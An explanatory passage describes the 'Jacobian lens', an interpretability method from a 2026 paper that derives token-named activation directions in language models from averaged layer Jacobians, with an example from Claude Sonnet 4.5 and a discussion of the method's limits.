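Language models already link some directions to words, because their last step computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses this to get named vectors at earlier layers without labelled examples. The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in one layer's activations affects the final layer's activations at the same position and later ones. It averages these derivatives over 1,000 ordinary text prompts to get a matrix J for the layer. With W as the matrix that turns final activations into token scores, the vectors are the rows of

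WJ

Each token has one row, which is named after it. The row for "stripes" shows which changes in the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write "stripes" now or later.

This approach removes two sources of error, because nobody has to choose photos of a concept or name units afterwards. Unlike a probe's weights, the vectors also depend on the model's output from the start. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five while introspecting, its activations matched "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

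The average can still hide differences between contexts, because effects that raise the score for "stripes" in some prompts and lower it in others cancel out. Because the vectors are gradients, the scale of the activations also distorts them, as it does a classifier's weights.

The method also has limits of its own. The basic version covers only concepts that the vocabulary expresses in a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The method also changes the meaning of "concept" from a property of the input to something the model is disposed to write. A direction that represents zebras could raise the score for "stripes" just because the two words often occur together, even if the text describes a zebra too far away for its stripes to be visible.
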